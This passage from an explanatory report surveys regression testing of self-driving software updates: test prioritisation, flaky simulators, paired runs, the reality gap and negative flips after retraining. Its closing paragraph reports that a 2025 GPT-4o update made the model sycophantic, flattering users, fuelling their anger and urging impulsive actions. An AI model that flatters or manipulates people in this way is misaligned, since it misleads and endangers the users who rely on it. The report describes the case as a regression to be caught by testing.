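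In 2023, Sepehr Sharifi and colleagues, including CoCoMagic co-author Lionel Briand, developed a closely related method to find the boundary between safe and hazardous situations for a machine-learning component in a self-driving car. Their algorithm also evolves two populations side by side, but it rewards candidates for being close to the boundary rather than for producing a large difference. Because the same scenario can turn out differently each time, they define the boundary by the probability of a hazard.

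None of these searches was designed to compare an old and a new version, but a developer could adapt them by finding scenarios in which the reference version only just succeeds, then running the updated version on the same scenarios. In the earlier braking example, this would mean testing the obstacle at 25 metres, where a delay of a tenth of a second causes a collision, before the one at 40 metres. The developer could reuse the scenarios for later updates without repeating the full search each time.

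A boundary search could miss cases that a search for large differences would find. In the pedestrian example, the original InterFuser stopped at a safe distance, so a search limited to scenarios it only narrowly passed might never have tried that junction. CoCoMagic found the case because the retrained version behaved so differently. A developer who can run only a limited number of simulations would do better to divide them between the two searches than to use them all on one.

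The choice of reference version also matters when updates are frequent. Suppose a developer accepts any update that removes no more than 20% of the margin in a scenario, then uses the updated version as the reference for the next comparison. After five such updates, the car could have lost two thirds of its original margin, although each update met the limit. To detect this, the developer would also have to compare each new version's margins with the original ones.

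## Experiments on repeating earlier tests after a change

Developers accumulate test scenarios over time, and rerunning all of them after every update soon takes too long. Each test is a simulated drive that lasts minutes, and the same update may have to work on many different vehicles.

Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, studied updates that manufacturers send to cars wirelessly and that owners may install or decline. Their 224 tests take 59 hours to run. They worked with three versions of a cruise-control function and four of a lane-keeping function, so a car could have any of 12 combinations. Running every test on every combination would take one computer about a month.

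Developers have three main ways to reduce the work of repeating tests. *Test selection* picks out the tests relevant to a particular change. *Test prioritisation* keeps every test but runs those most likely to fail first. *Test-suite reduction* removes tests that duplicate others. For example, *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) splits long driving recordings into segments, so that developers can remove some and rank the rest.

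Prioritisation is the safest of these, because a developer who runs the whole list skips no tests. Selection and reduction can both miss a regression, because two tests that were duplicates for the old software may behave differently on the new version.

### Ranking tests by the old safety margin

Bombarda and colleagues developed CRISP, a framework that uses the reference version's safety margins to decide which tests to run on the updated version. They reason that a test the reference version barely passed is more likely to fail after a change than one it passed easily. Developers calculate the margins once and can reuse them for later updates.

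The team tried CRISP on a simulated car with two driver-assistance functions. Cruise control had to stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and lane keeping had to hold the car within a metre of the lane's centre. The team combined seven vehicles, including a city car, a pickup truck and a sports car, with 22 driving scenarios, 12 of which copied real roads such as the A4 near Bergamo. Testing both functions in every combination would have taken 308 tests, but they left out lane-keeping tests on some straight roads. The reference version passed all 224 remaining tests.

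They then made five updates and ran the tests for the affected function on each one:

| Update | Tests that failed | First failure in CRISP's order | First failure expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control can use only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | Test 3 | Test 2.9 |
| Cruise control follows at 10 m instead of 20 m and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | Test 9 | Test 5.6 |
| Lane keeping can use only 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | Test 1 | Test 2.7 |
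| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | Test 1 | Test 3.5 |
| Lane keeping receives a tenth of the true road curvature | 7 of 91 | Test 1 | Test 11.5 |

The last column gives the average position of the first failure if the tests run in random order, which is (tests + 1) ÷ (failing tests + 1). CRISP put a failing test at the top of the list for every lane-keeping update, but it did no better than chance for cruise control. It performed better on a measure that covers all the failures, with the average failing test about a quarter of the way down its list, compared with halfway down a random one.

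The team also compared CRISP with AP-DISC, which starts with tests whose output signals contain abrupt jumps. AP-DISC found the first failure after 1.6 tests on average, compared with 3.0 for CRISP, but was slightly slower at finding failures overall.

These updates were so drastic that a quarter of all the tests failed. A routine update might break one test or none, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about small differences. The margin theorem is a better reason to use CRISP when differences are small. If an update shifts every run only slightly, it can break only the tests at the top of CRISP's list, whereas a drastic update can break tests anywhere on the list.

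### Using one vehicle to represent the others

CRISP can also skip tests. For each scenario, it compares the seven vehicles' old margins. If the largest and smallest differ by no more than a chosen threshold, CRISP runs only the vehicle with the smallest margin and applies its result to all seven. In the Pacific Coast Highway scenario, the margins differed by at most 0.94 metres, so the pickup truck could represent the rest.

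With the highest thresholds, CRISP saved about 3.3 hours per update on average and found 78.8% of the failing tests. A skipped failing test counted as found if the vehicle representing it failed. The relevant baseline for the time saved is the tests for one function, which took about 15 hours for cruise control and 9.5 for lane keeping, rather than the 59 hours for the whole collection. The saving was between 26% and 30%.

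Going by the published percentages, CRISP missed 31 of 134 failing tests. More than half of these, 17, came from the update that shortened lane keeping's planning. CRISP missed seven for the update that weakened braking, six for the weaker steering, one for the shorter following distance and none for the curvature update.

CRISP found at least one failure for every update, which is enough to hold back a release. Even in the worst case, it found 8 of 25 failures. The greater danger is that engineers could correct the known failures, rerun the same selection, and release an update that still fails on a vehicle they skipped.

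Selection is also risky when an update breaks only one test, as a subtle regression might. If CRISP missed that test as often as it missed such tests in the experiment, more than one in five of these updates would pass. Selection saves about three hours of computer time, but the developer could also shorten the wait by running tests on several computers at once.

Old margins are a poor guide when an update changes the quantity that the requirement measures, as when cruise control starts to follow at half the distance. They can also be unreliable when vehicles that used to behave alike respond differently to an update. For example, suppose two cars used to stay inside the lane limit by 30 and 35 centimetres, and an update reduces the first car's margin by 20 centimetres and the second's by 50. CRISP would test only the first car, which still passes, and would assume that the second passes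 too, but the second would now exceed the limit by 15 centimetres.

Bombarda and colleagues found that a cautious threshold saved time on the cruise-control updates without missing any failures. For lane keeping, where the differences between vehicles mattered more, every threshold changed the detection rate.

### Ranking tests by the shape of the road

Developers can also rank tests without using margins from earlier runs. *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (2021) presents SDC-Prioritizer, which uses only road features known before a test runs. Its genetic algorithm orders the tests so that dissimilar roads come early, and also accounts for how long each test takes. The version that treats variety and running time as separate goals made better use of test time than random ordering or a simple greedy method.

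SDC-Prioritizer makes fewer assumptions than CRISP about how an update will affect the car, which helps after a drastic change. But it cannot identify a gentle bend where the old software almost left the lane, so CRISP should be better at finding the effects of a small change.

Later work combines road shape with driving behaviour. In the doctoral thesis *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Ali groups road sections by both and picks tests from the groups. This reduced the resources needed for testing by up to 89% and kept most of the tests that revealed failures. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a car would leave its lane. The models were most accurate when they used both kinds of information. However, driving behaviour can be recorded only when a car drives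 the road. To predict results for an update without running it, a developer would have to use the old version's behaviour and assume that it still applies.

### When a demanding scenario becomes easy

All these methods reuse existing scenarios. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020) argue in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* that this is generally unsound. They describe a car that changes lane into a gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. Engineers correct the software and repeat the test. The software now classifies the gap as too narrow and the car stays in its lane, so the test passes. But the test no longer checks whether the car keeps its distance when changing lanes, and the car may still come too close in a slightly larger gap.

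They support the argument with an experiment on three versions of a lane-changing system. Version A aimed to stay half a second behind other cars. Version B increased this to 1.2 seconds. Version C kept the longer gap but adjusted its speed more gently, as a developer might do for comfort. For each version, a search algorithm ran 400 simulations to find the scenario with the smallest safety margin. The team then ran all three versions in all three scenarios. The margin is the distance left before the car breaks a minimum safe distance:

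| Scenario | Margin of version A | Margin of version B | Margin of version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest found for A | −14.0 m | 5.6 m | −3.1 m |
| Hardest found for B | 2.6 m | 2.8 m | −3.0 m |
| Hardest found for C | 20.2 m | 20.5 m | −4.2 m |

Version A violated the safe distance by 14 metres in the hardest scenario found for it, but passed the hardest scenarios found for B and C. A developer who tested it only with those two scenarios would have missed the fault.

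The results count less against regression testing if the changes are considered in the order the team made them. When B became C, both of the older scenarios revealed the new fault, although the violation in them was about 3 metres instead of 4.2. Reuse would have failed if the developer had gone from B back to A, perhaps to make the car less hesitant. In B's hardest scenario, that change reduces the margin from 2.8 to 2.6 metres, which a tester could easily dismiss, but in A's hardest scenario it turns a margin of 5.6 metres into a violation of 14.

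Hauer and colleagues do accept reusing old tests if engineers can show that the tests are still demanding, for instance because they know that the car's driving behaviour has not changed. That condition is hard to meet for an update, because engineers usually run the tests to find out whether the behaviour has changed.

There is some evidence that scenarios remain useful across different software. SDC-Prioritizer's rankings worked with two driving engines and several driving styles. But Ali found that rankings transferred only partly between two driving models, because some roads were difficult for both and others exposed a weakness in only one.

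A developer can also check whether a reused test still exercises the behaviour it was designed to check. In the lane-change example, comparing the two versions' paths would reveal that the updated car never changed lanes, which a pass-or-fail result would not. The developer could then widen the gap until the car changed lanes. A full new search for every version is more thorough but slower. At two minutes per CoCoMagic test, 400 simulations would take more than 13 hours for a single kind of scenario. Old tests are still worth keeping because they can show whether a corrected fault has come back.

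### Exact comparison on recorded drives

An exact comparison avoids the need to decide which differences are large enough to matter. openpilot's *Process replay* test makes this kind of comparison. If recorded drives produce outputs that differ from the stored ones, a developer has to correct the change or accept it as intentional. The test uses one recording for each make of car.

Once a developer accepts a change, the new outputs become the reference for later tests. The developer can also tell the test to ignore particular fields or messages.

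This method is good at catching side effects. A programmer who tidies up a stopping-distance formula expects no change in the outputs, so even a tiny difference is informative. An engineer who adjusts the steering for one make of car expects new outputs only from that make's recording. If another make's outputs change too, the adjustment has had an unintended effect.

An exact comparison works only if the same code always produces the same output from the same recording. An unchanged program may respond differently if two messages arrive in a different order. *Simulate, Validate, Repeat*, a paper on recording and replaying test data, describes a way to prevent this by forcing programs to run in a fixed sequence.

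Neural networks are harder to test in this way. A copy of openpilot's test code published by Qodo, a maker of software-testing tools, excludes the programs that run the driving and driver-monitoring networks. Retraining a network might slightly change nearly all of its outputs. An exact test would then fail every time without showing which differences mattered.

The test also cannot show closed-loop behaviour, because the recorded inputs do not change in response to the new outputs. If the updated code steers slightly further left, the test shows the new steering command, but not whether the car would correct itself or drift out of its lane. After that point, the updated code receives inputs recorded from positions it might never have reached itself, so a developer cannot add up the later differences to work out where the car would end up.

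The test also relies on developers' judgement. After a large intended change, a developer might replace hundreds of stored outputs at once and accept an accidental difference among them. Developers may also be able to explain a change that is still unsafe, as the Patriot's clock error showed.

### Simulators that change their verdict

Many closed-loop simulators can give different results for the same scenario. Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with the same software.

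*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) ran each test ten times, using five combinations of simulator and driving software. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) also ran each scenario ten times. It counted a scenario as potentially flaky if the number of violations of any kind changed between runs, so some of its flaky scenarios may have failed every time.

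| Study | Simulator and driving software | Tests | Flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, simple controller | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 0–40% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver in traffic | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |
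| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser++ (end-to-end) | 128 | 31% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive, small neural network | 200 | 0% |

The rate varied within these ranges depending on the requirement, such as staying in lane or keeping clear of other vehicles. The two BeamNG results suggest that it also depends on the test situation, since it was far lower on an empty road.

In one CARLA scenario, the car approached a four-way stop at the same time as another vehicle. Over ten runs, it crossed safely in some and in others got stuck, hit the other vehicle or caused several collisions. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in position, perhaps from rounding, grew as the vehicles reacted to each other. Other possible causes are tasks that run in an unpredictable order, code that depends on the computer's clock, and game engines designed for graphics rather than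 repeatability. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, repeated every movement exactly.

Researchers sometimes discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1–5% of its tests were flaky and left them out of its dataset. Amini and colleagues argue against discarding such tests. They watched recordings of 40 flaky tests and found only one with a physically impossible event, in which the streets disappeared. The rest showed unstable control or ordinary variations in driving, which could point to real faults.

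Discarding flaky tests is especially unwise when developers are looking for small differences, because they may be the tests most sensitive to an update. Slight variation between runs can change a verdict only if the car was already close to failing, and a slight change in the software could do the same.

A single run can easily miss a problem. When Amini and colleagues ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, the number of tests that revealed a lane violation with the simple controller rose from 203 to 611. Single runs can also raise false alarms, as CoCoMagic's repeat runs showed. To avoid repeating every test, Amini and colleagues trained models to predict from one run whether a test was flaky. The models scored between 82% and 96% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, so developers could reserve most repeat runs for the tests that need them.

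Two simulators can also disagree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* proposes running tests in more than one simulator and placing more trust in results they agree on. If both simulators show a regression after an update, it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. But if only one models tyre grip accurately, a developer who insists on agreement could dismiss a real regression on wet roads.

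### Repeatable tests for the planner

Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, found a way to repeat one part of a noisy simulation exactly. They found that in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, the planning module always produces the same plan from the same input. But during a simulation, the timing of messages from the other modules varies slightly from run to run, so the planner receives different inputs.

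The team used eight existing tools to generate 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, of which 658 ended in a collision. They reran those 658 scenarios nine times. Each repetition reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, and only 471 occurred in every run. In one scenario, Apollo usually waited behind a car at a red light, but occasionally pulled up beside it, turned left across its path and hit it.

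DeFT records the messages that the modules exchange during the original run. It then works out which messages the planner had when it made each plan, feeds them back in the same sequence, and checks that the planner produces the same plan. For all 658 collisions, DeFT reproduced the faulty plan on every attempt. It matched 97% of the original plans exactly, while rerunning the simulations matched about 0.5%. It also took between 44% and 78% less time than rerunning a simulation until the failure came back.

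With this method, any change in a plan must come from the updated planner, not from message timing. A developer can use it to check whether the updated planner still makes a known mistake. However, a DeFT test stops failing once the planner's output is no longer close to the faulty plan, even if the new plan is dangerous in another way. For example, the car might no longer turn across the waiting vehicle but brake too late behind it. Like openpilot's replay test, DeFT is open-loop, so the developer still needs a closed-loop simulation to find out what happens next.

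### How many runs reveal a 0.1-second delay

If noise is unavoidable, a developer has to run both versions enough times to tell a real difference from noise. In the earlier example, braking 0.1 seconds later moved the car's stopping point by 1.4 metres. Random changes in traffic may alter the stopping margin by more than that between runs.

*Paired runs* remove much of this variation. A simulator's *seed* is a number that determines its random events, such as when a pedestrian steps out. The developer runs both versions with the same seed, subtracts one margin from the other, and repeats this with new seeds. The old and new versions might stop 9.1 and 7.9 metres short of the pedestrian with one seed, and 2.0 and 0.4 metres short with another. The margins vary widely between seeds, but the update reduces them by similar amounts, 1.2 and 1.6 metres.

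Some noise usually remains even with the same seed. Suppose that changing the seed makes the margin vary with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and that repeating a run with the same seed adds a smaller random variation. The table shows how many runs a developer needs for a 90% chance of detecting the 1.4-metre loss, using a standard t-test with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

| Standard deviation with the same seed | Pairs needed | Runs of each version needed without pairing |
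|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 5 | 102 |
| 1 m | 13 | 110 |
| 2 m | 46 | 143 |

In the middle case, pairing reduces the total from 220 runs to 26. At two minutes a run, the tests take less than an hour instead of more than seven hours.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least ten runs per scenario as a rule of thumb for checking whether a simulator is flaky. Ten unpaired runs of each version would detect the braking delay only about 15% of the time in the middle case. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a delay of 0.01 seconds would take about 1,100 pairs of runs.

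Two versions can behave differently even when a test finds no significant difference. With 13 pairs in the middle case, the average loss would typically be uncertain by about 0.85 metres in either direction, so a measured loss of zero would still be compatible with a real loss of 0.8 metres.

Pairing can also stop working partway through a run. If the updated car arrives at a junction slightly later, other drivers may react differently and the simulator may use its random numbers in a different order. If either happens, the two runs have little in common afterwards except their seed. Developers can reduce this problem by giving each road user a separate sequence of random numbers, but other drivers will still react to what the car does.

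### From the simulator to the road

More runs reduce random error but do not correct a simulator that is consistently wrong. The difference between simulated and real results is known as the *reality gap*. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that this gap hides failures that would occur on the road when the simulation is easier than real driving, and that it can also produce failures that would never happen there.

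One review covered 235 studies that try to measure or reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those 61 do not necessarily show which inaccuracies change whether a test passes or fails. A simulated camera image may look unrealistic without affecting how the car drives, while a small error in simulated brake response could let a car pass a test when it would really have collided.

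Comparing two versions in the same simulator cancels some of these errors. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 7 m/s² but the real one brakes at only 6 m/s² on a damp road. If the new version brakes 0.1 seconds later from 50 km/h, the stopping distance grows by 1.4 metres in both cases, so the simulator gives the correct difference between the versions. But the real car needs 2.3 metres more to stop than the simulated one, which reduces its safety margin by the same amount. The margin might fall from 3 metres to 1.6 in the simulator, but from 0.7 metres to −0.7 on the road.

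The errors do not cancel if the update changes how the car responds to something the simulator represents badly. A retrained pedestrian detector might work as well as the old one on clean simulated images but need an extra camera frame to detect someone when there is glare on a real windscreen. Both versions would brake at the same moment in simulation, and the delay would appear only on the road.

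Road testing alone cannot establish that a software change is safe, because showing that a car's fatality rate is comparable to human drivers' would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and a change can require new evidence. Developers can instead use a test track to check the scenarios with the smallest simulated margins. They can measure how quickly the real car brakes and how soon its sensors detect a dummy pedestrian, then use those measurements to correct the simulated margins.

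## Studies of retrained models that improve on average and worsen in some cases

Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for the update. Researchers have measured how often retraining turns a right answer into a wrong one, mostly in models that label photographs.

### Why retraining changes so many outputs

A code edit usually affects behaviour only when the edited lines run. Most parameters in a neural network contribute to most outputs, so retraining shifts nearly all the outputs slightly, and some of these shifts are enough to change the model's answer.

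Some of the shift comes from new data, but much of it comes from chance. Training starts with random parameter values and feeds the network shuffled examples in small batches. Processors also round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) lists batches, starting values, data preparation and hardware as reasons repeating the same training can produce models with "drastically different predictions on the same datapoints".

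Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) report in *Positive-Congruent Training* that two copies of the image-recognition network ResNet-152, trained from different starting values, each labelled 78.3% of test photographs correctly, but the two copies' labels differed on 10.4% of the photographs. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) analyses such disagreements by treating each trained model as one of many that are almost equally good overall but conflict on individual cases.

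*Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) suggests that the disagreements can be especially severe on atypical examples with rare features, which on a road might include a pedestrian carrying a mattress. It also suggests using the differences between retrainings of the same version as a baseline, since two different versions should differ at least that much. A developer could therefore retrain the reference version several times on its original data and attribute to the new data only the differences that exceed this baseline. A single retrained version, as in the InterFuser experiment, is not enough to separate the effect of extra data from that of chance.

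### Counting what an update breaks

A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The *negative flip rate* is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test cases. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a pedestrian detector on 10,000 scenes. The old model makes 500 errors and the new one makes 400, of which 200 are new:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
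|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 |

An update raises a model's accuracy on 10,000 scenes from 95% to 96%. It fixes 300 scenes and breaks 200, so the negative flip rate, the share of all scenes that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, is 2%. Accuracy would rise by the same amount if the update fixed 100 scenes and broke none, or if it fixed all 500 old errors and made 400 new ones.

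Yan and colleagues also calculate a relative rate, because a more accurate model has fewer errors that could be flips. If the two models' errors were independent, the new model would get 4% of the 9,500 previously correct scenes wrong, or 380. It actually gets 200 of them wrong, so the relative rate is 53%.

*Churn*, a broader measure, counts every changed answer, whether better, worse or neither. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) calls a change from one wrong answer to another benign. That is reasonable when all errors are equally harmful, but in driving they may not be. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist will probably still brake, but it may not if it mistakes the pedestrian for a shadow.

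### Churn and the cost of checking an update

Early interest in churn was partly practical. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) pointed out that unnecessary changes make it harder to tell whether an update is an improvement. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. If the new model only corrects old errors, churn is 1%, and checking ten changed answers is enough to show a statistically significant improvement. If the new model fixes 10% of cases and breaks 9%, churn is 19%, and a developer has to check almost 1,000 changed answers to be confident that the new model is better.

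"Launch and Iterate: Reducing Prediction Churn" describes a way to reduce churn, the share of predictions that change when a new model replaces an old one, by training the new model on a blend of the correct labels and the old model's predictions. The method reduced churn in all nine combinations of three public datasets and three learning methods, typically by about 20% and at most by 46%. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points compared with ordinary retraining. In one test on Twitter data, reducing churn by 30% raised from 42% to 87% the chance that checking 100 changed predictions would confirm the new model's improvement.

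Lower churn makes it more practical for a safety assessor to investigate every difference. In the pedestrian example, the assessor would have to examine at least 500 changed scenes, but only 100 if the update had broken nothing. Statistical tests are of little use when an update changes very few cases. Cormier and colleagues describe a change that affects ten examples out of 10,000, where nine of the ten must be improvements to reach significance. An assessor could instead examine all ten individually.

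### Updates that break users' trust

A person who supervises a machine learns where it tends to fail. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to that knowledge after an update. They hired online workers to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing if they had the correct answer computed instead. Always accepting the advice would earn nothing on average, so to make money workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

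Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. Others received an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved workers' results, but workers who received the incompatible one did worse than those whose Marvin had not changed, because they had to learn the new pattern of errors.

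*Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) notes that drivers who supervise semi-autonomous cars face the same problem. Relearning is probably harder on a road than in the game, because Marvin's errors followed a simple rule and workers learned at once whether they had been right, while a driver may meet a new failure only once, in traffic. This argument against negative flips applies less directly to driverless taxis, which have no supervisor on board.

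Bansal and colleagues also retrained models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, increasing the training examples from 200 to 5,000. All the models improved on average, but they correctly predicted only 40–76% of the cases that the old models had got right. Because the old models were trained on so little data, an update to a mature system should normally make fewer correct predictions wrong.

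### Training against negative flips

Yan and colleagues use the term *positive-congruent training* for training that reduces both errors and negative flips. Their main method builds on *distillation*, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues proved in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) that distilling from the old model is equivalent to training the new one under an explicit limit on churn. But ordinary distillation also trains the new model to reproduce the old one's mistakes.

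*Focal distillation* puts more weight on examples that the old model got right. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective for each example:

penalty = (α + β × [1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0]) × distance between the two models' outputs

With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty on the new model for departing from the old model's answer is six times as large when that answer was right as when it was wrong. Yan and colleagues tried this on a small network, ResNet-18, trained twice on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The negative flip rate was 6.44% with no treatment, 3.90% with ordinary distillation and 2.35% with focal distillation. With β = 20 the emphasis was too strong, and the rate rose to 6.94%, higher than with no treatment.

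The cost in accuracy depended on the update. The table compares ordinary training with focal distillation:

| Update | New model's error rate, ordinary → focal | Negative flip rate, ordinary → focal |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, retrained on ImageNet | 30.29% → 30.47% | 6.44% → 2.35% |
| Same network, retrained on iNaturalist (wildlife photographs) | 41.06% → 41.78% | 7.77% → 2.71% |
| Larger network | 25.85% → 26.53% | 4.89% → 2.92% |
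| Larger network and more training data | 23.81% → 27.90% | 3.56% → 2.44% |
| Twice as many categories | 23.65% → 25.11% | 8.05% → 7.37% |

For the simple ImageNet retraining, focal distillation prevented about 409 negative flips per 10,000 photographs and added 18 errors overall. For the larger network with more data, it prevented about 112 negative flips and added 409 errors, probably because the old model was much weaker than the new one and staying close to it gave up much of the improvement. A developer who judged this second update by negative flips alone would choose focal distillation, even though it makes more errors overall.

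Yan and colleagues found negative flips even when they made the new model by fine-tuning the old one, as many driving developers do for a new city. *Ensembles*, which average the outputs of several networks, produced fewer. Averaging 16 networks in each version reduced the negative flip rate to 1.70% and also lowered the error rate, but Yan and colleagues consider this impractical in large systems because of the computing it requires.

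New categories remained the hardest case for focal distillation. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) attribute the negative flips that occur when categories are added to shrinking margins. The margin is the correct category's score minus the highest score of any other category, and it tends to narrow as a network learns more categories. The researchers add a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores during training, which forces the network to learn stronger evidence for the old categories, and then remove the bonus. They also distil from two models, the old one and a separately trained new one.

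This reduced negative flips on ImageNet from 9.15% to about 6%, and on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs, from 14.04% to 9.26%. On ImageNet, one variant also had a slightly lower overall error rate than ordinary training, while another's was more than a percentage point higher. Reducing flips therefore doesn't always lower accuracy, but even the better results left roughly one ImageNet photograph in 16 newly misclassified.

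### Predicting which cases will flip

A network's confidence gives some warning of a flip. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that two training runs become less likely to disagree on a case as their confidence in it increases, much as a larger safety margin tolerates a larger difference in behaviour. In practice, though, confidence does not identify flips reliably. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tended to be uncertain cases but were not clearly separate from the rest, and Ricci and colleagues warn that even high-confidence answers can flip.

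The size of the change in a model's output does not reliably predict new errors either. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined this signal and several others, including confidence, in language models, and concluded that none universally predicts which answers an update will make wrong. This is a reason not to use a single size threshold to select cases for review, at least for language models.

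### From flips to physical risk

A negative flip rate gives every scene equal weight and depends on which scenes the developer collected, so it does not estimate risk. The 200 newly wrong scenes in the pedestrian example could all contain people on distant pavements, or a few could contain someone directly in the car's path. Most of the studies above count errors on still photographs or in data tables, where the model's output does not control any physical movement.

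How long a failure lasts also matters. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image may detect them in the next, but if it misses the same person in every image because of unusual clothing, the car may never brake. Each of these failures could count as one flip in a collection of unrelated photographs.

A negative flip rate also leaves out any loss of safety margin that stops short of failure, like the taxi's in the narrow street.

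People can disagree about what to do with an update that corrects errors in 300 scenes and introduces errors in 200 others, even when they have good estimates of harm. If the errors are equally dangerous, blocking the update leaves more danger on the road. But the developer may already know the old failures and have arranged routes or supervision to avoid them, while the new ones are unfamiliar. This is a reason to investigate the 200 scenes before release, and perhaps to add precautions, but not to assume that the old version is safer.

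### Retrained driving models and robots

Closed-loop driving tests can show the consequence of each flip. In the *ContinualDrive* run described earlier, Li and colleagues found two newly passed scenarios and one newly failed, a negative flip rate of one in 56, or 1.8%. A negative flip here is a failed drive, which is much closer to harm than a wrong label. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of driving, one negative flip in 56 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%.

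Larger tests can still be inconclusive when failures are rare. *MOVER* (2026) compared versions of a driving planner on more than 15,000 checks for collisions. One version had 29 collisions and another had 18, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.14). So even a test this large might not establish that an update had increased collisions by 60%.

Chance in training adds to this uncertainty. *PRISM* (2026) repeated the training of an end-to-end driving model and found significant variation, particularly in collision rates. It therefore compared designs mainly by the distance between the model's planned path and the recorded one. That measure varied less, but it reflects harm less directly, and in the *ContinualDrive* experiment open-loop error did not reliably show whether updates improved closed-loop driving.

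A model's average score can be very stable across retraining. *CLOVER* (2026) trained a driving planner three times from different random seeds, and the planner's average score on the NAVSIM benchmark varied by less than 0.02 points. The three planners may still have driven differently in individual scenes, since the two copies of ResNet-152 also had equal averages but differed on individual cases.

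*What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained one robot-arm control model five times, and its success rate ranged from 77.2% to 80.0%. A rival design ranged from 75.5% to 79.0%. The ranges overlap, but the first model had the higher success rate whenever both used the same seed, by between 0.5 and 1.7 percentage points. A developer who compared one run of each with different seeds could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

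Training a model repeatedly can also reveal differences in timing. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), the same trained model scored differently when retested, and training with different seeds produced models that behaved differently. For one model, SmolVLA, the seed seemed mainly to affect how strongly it had learned to copy the idle period at the start of the human demonstrations. In a robot arm, a slow start may only waste time, but a similar delay before braking could cause a collision.

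Developers who train several candidate models could choose the one with the fewest dangerous regressions instead of the one with the highest average score. They would need to confirm the choice on new scenarios, because the chosen model may have done well by luck on the scenarios used to select it.

Another approach limits how much of the system changes. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studied updates to the perception part of end-to-end driving systems in CARLA. It compared retraining everything downstream with *stitching*, which leaves the downstream networks fixed and adds a small layer to translate the new perception output into the form they expect. The results suggest that after a small shift in driving conditions, the old and new outputs differ by little more than a linear transformation, so a small translation layer may be enough.

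Retraining the downstream parts can also go wrong in ways that engineers can diagnose. Wu and colleagues investigated why one pedestrian detector lost almost seven points of precision after they improved the distance estimates it used. The new estimates were probably noisier for faraway pedestrians, which made it harder for the detector to learn what any pedestrian looks like. When they trained detectors only on people within 20 metres, the new estimates improved precision from 30.53 to 34.20, still slightly below the detector's 34.42 before the update.

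### Language models

The best-documented cases of companies releasing a subtle regression after favourable tests involve language models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

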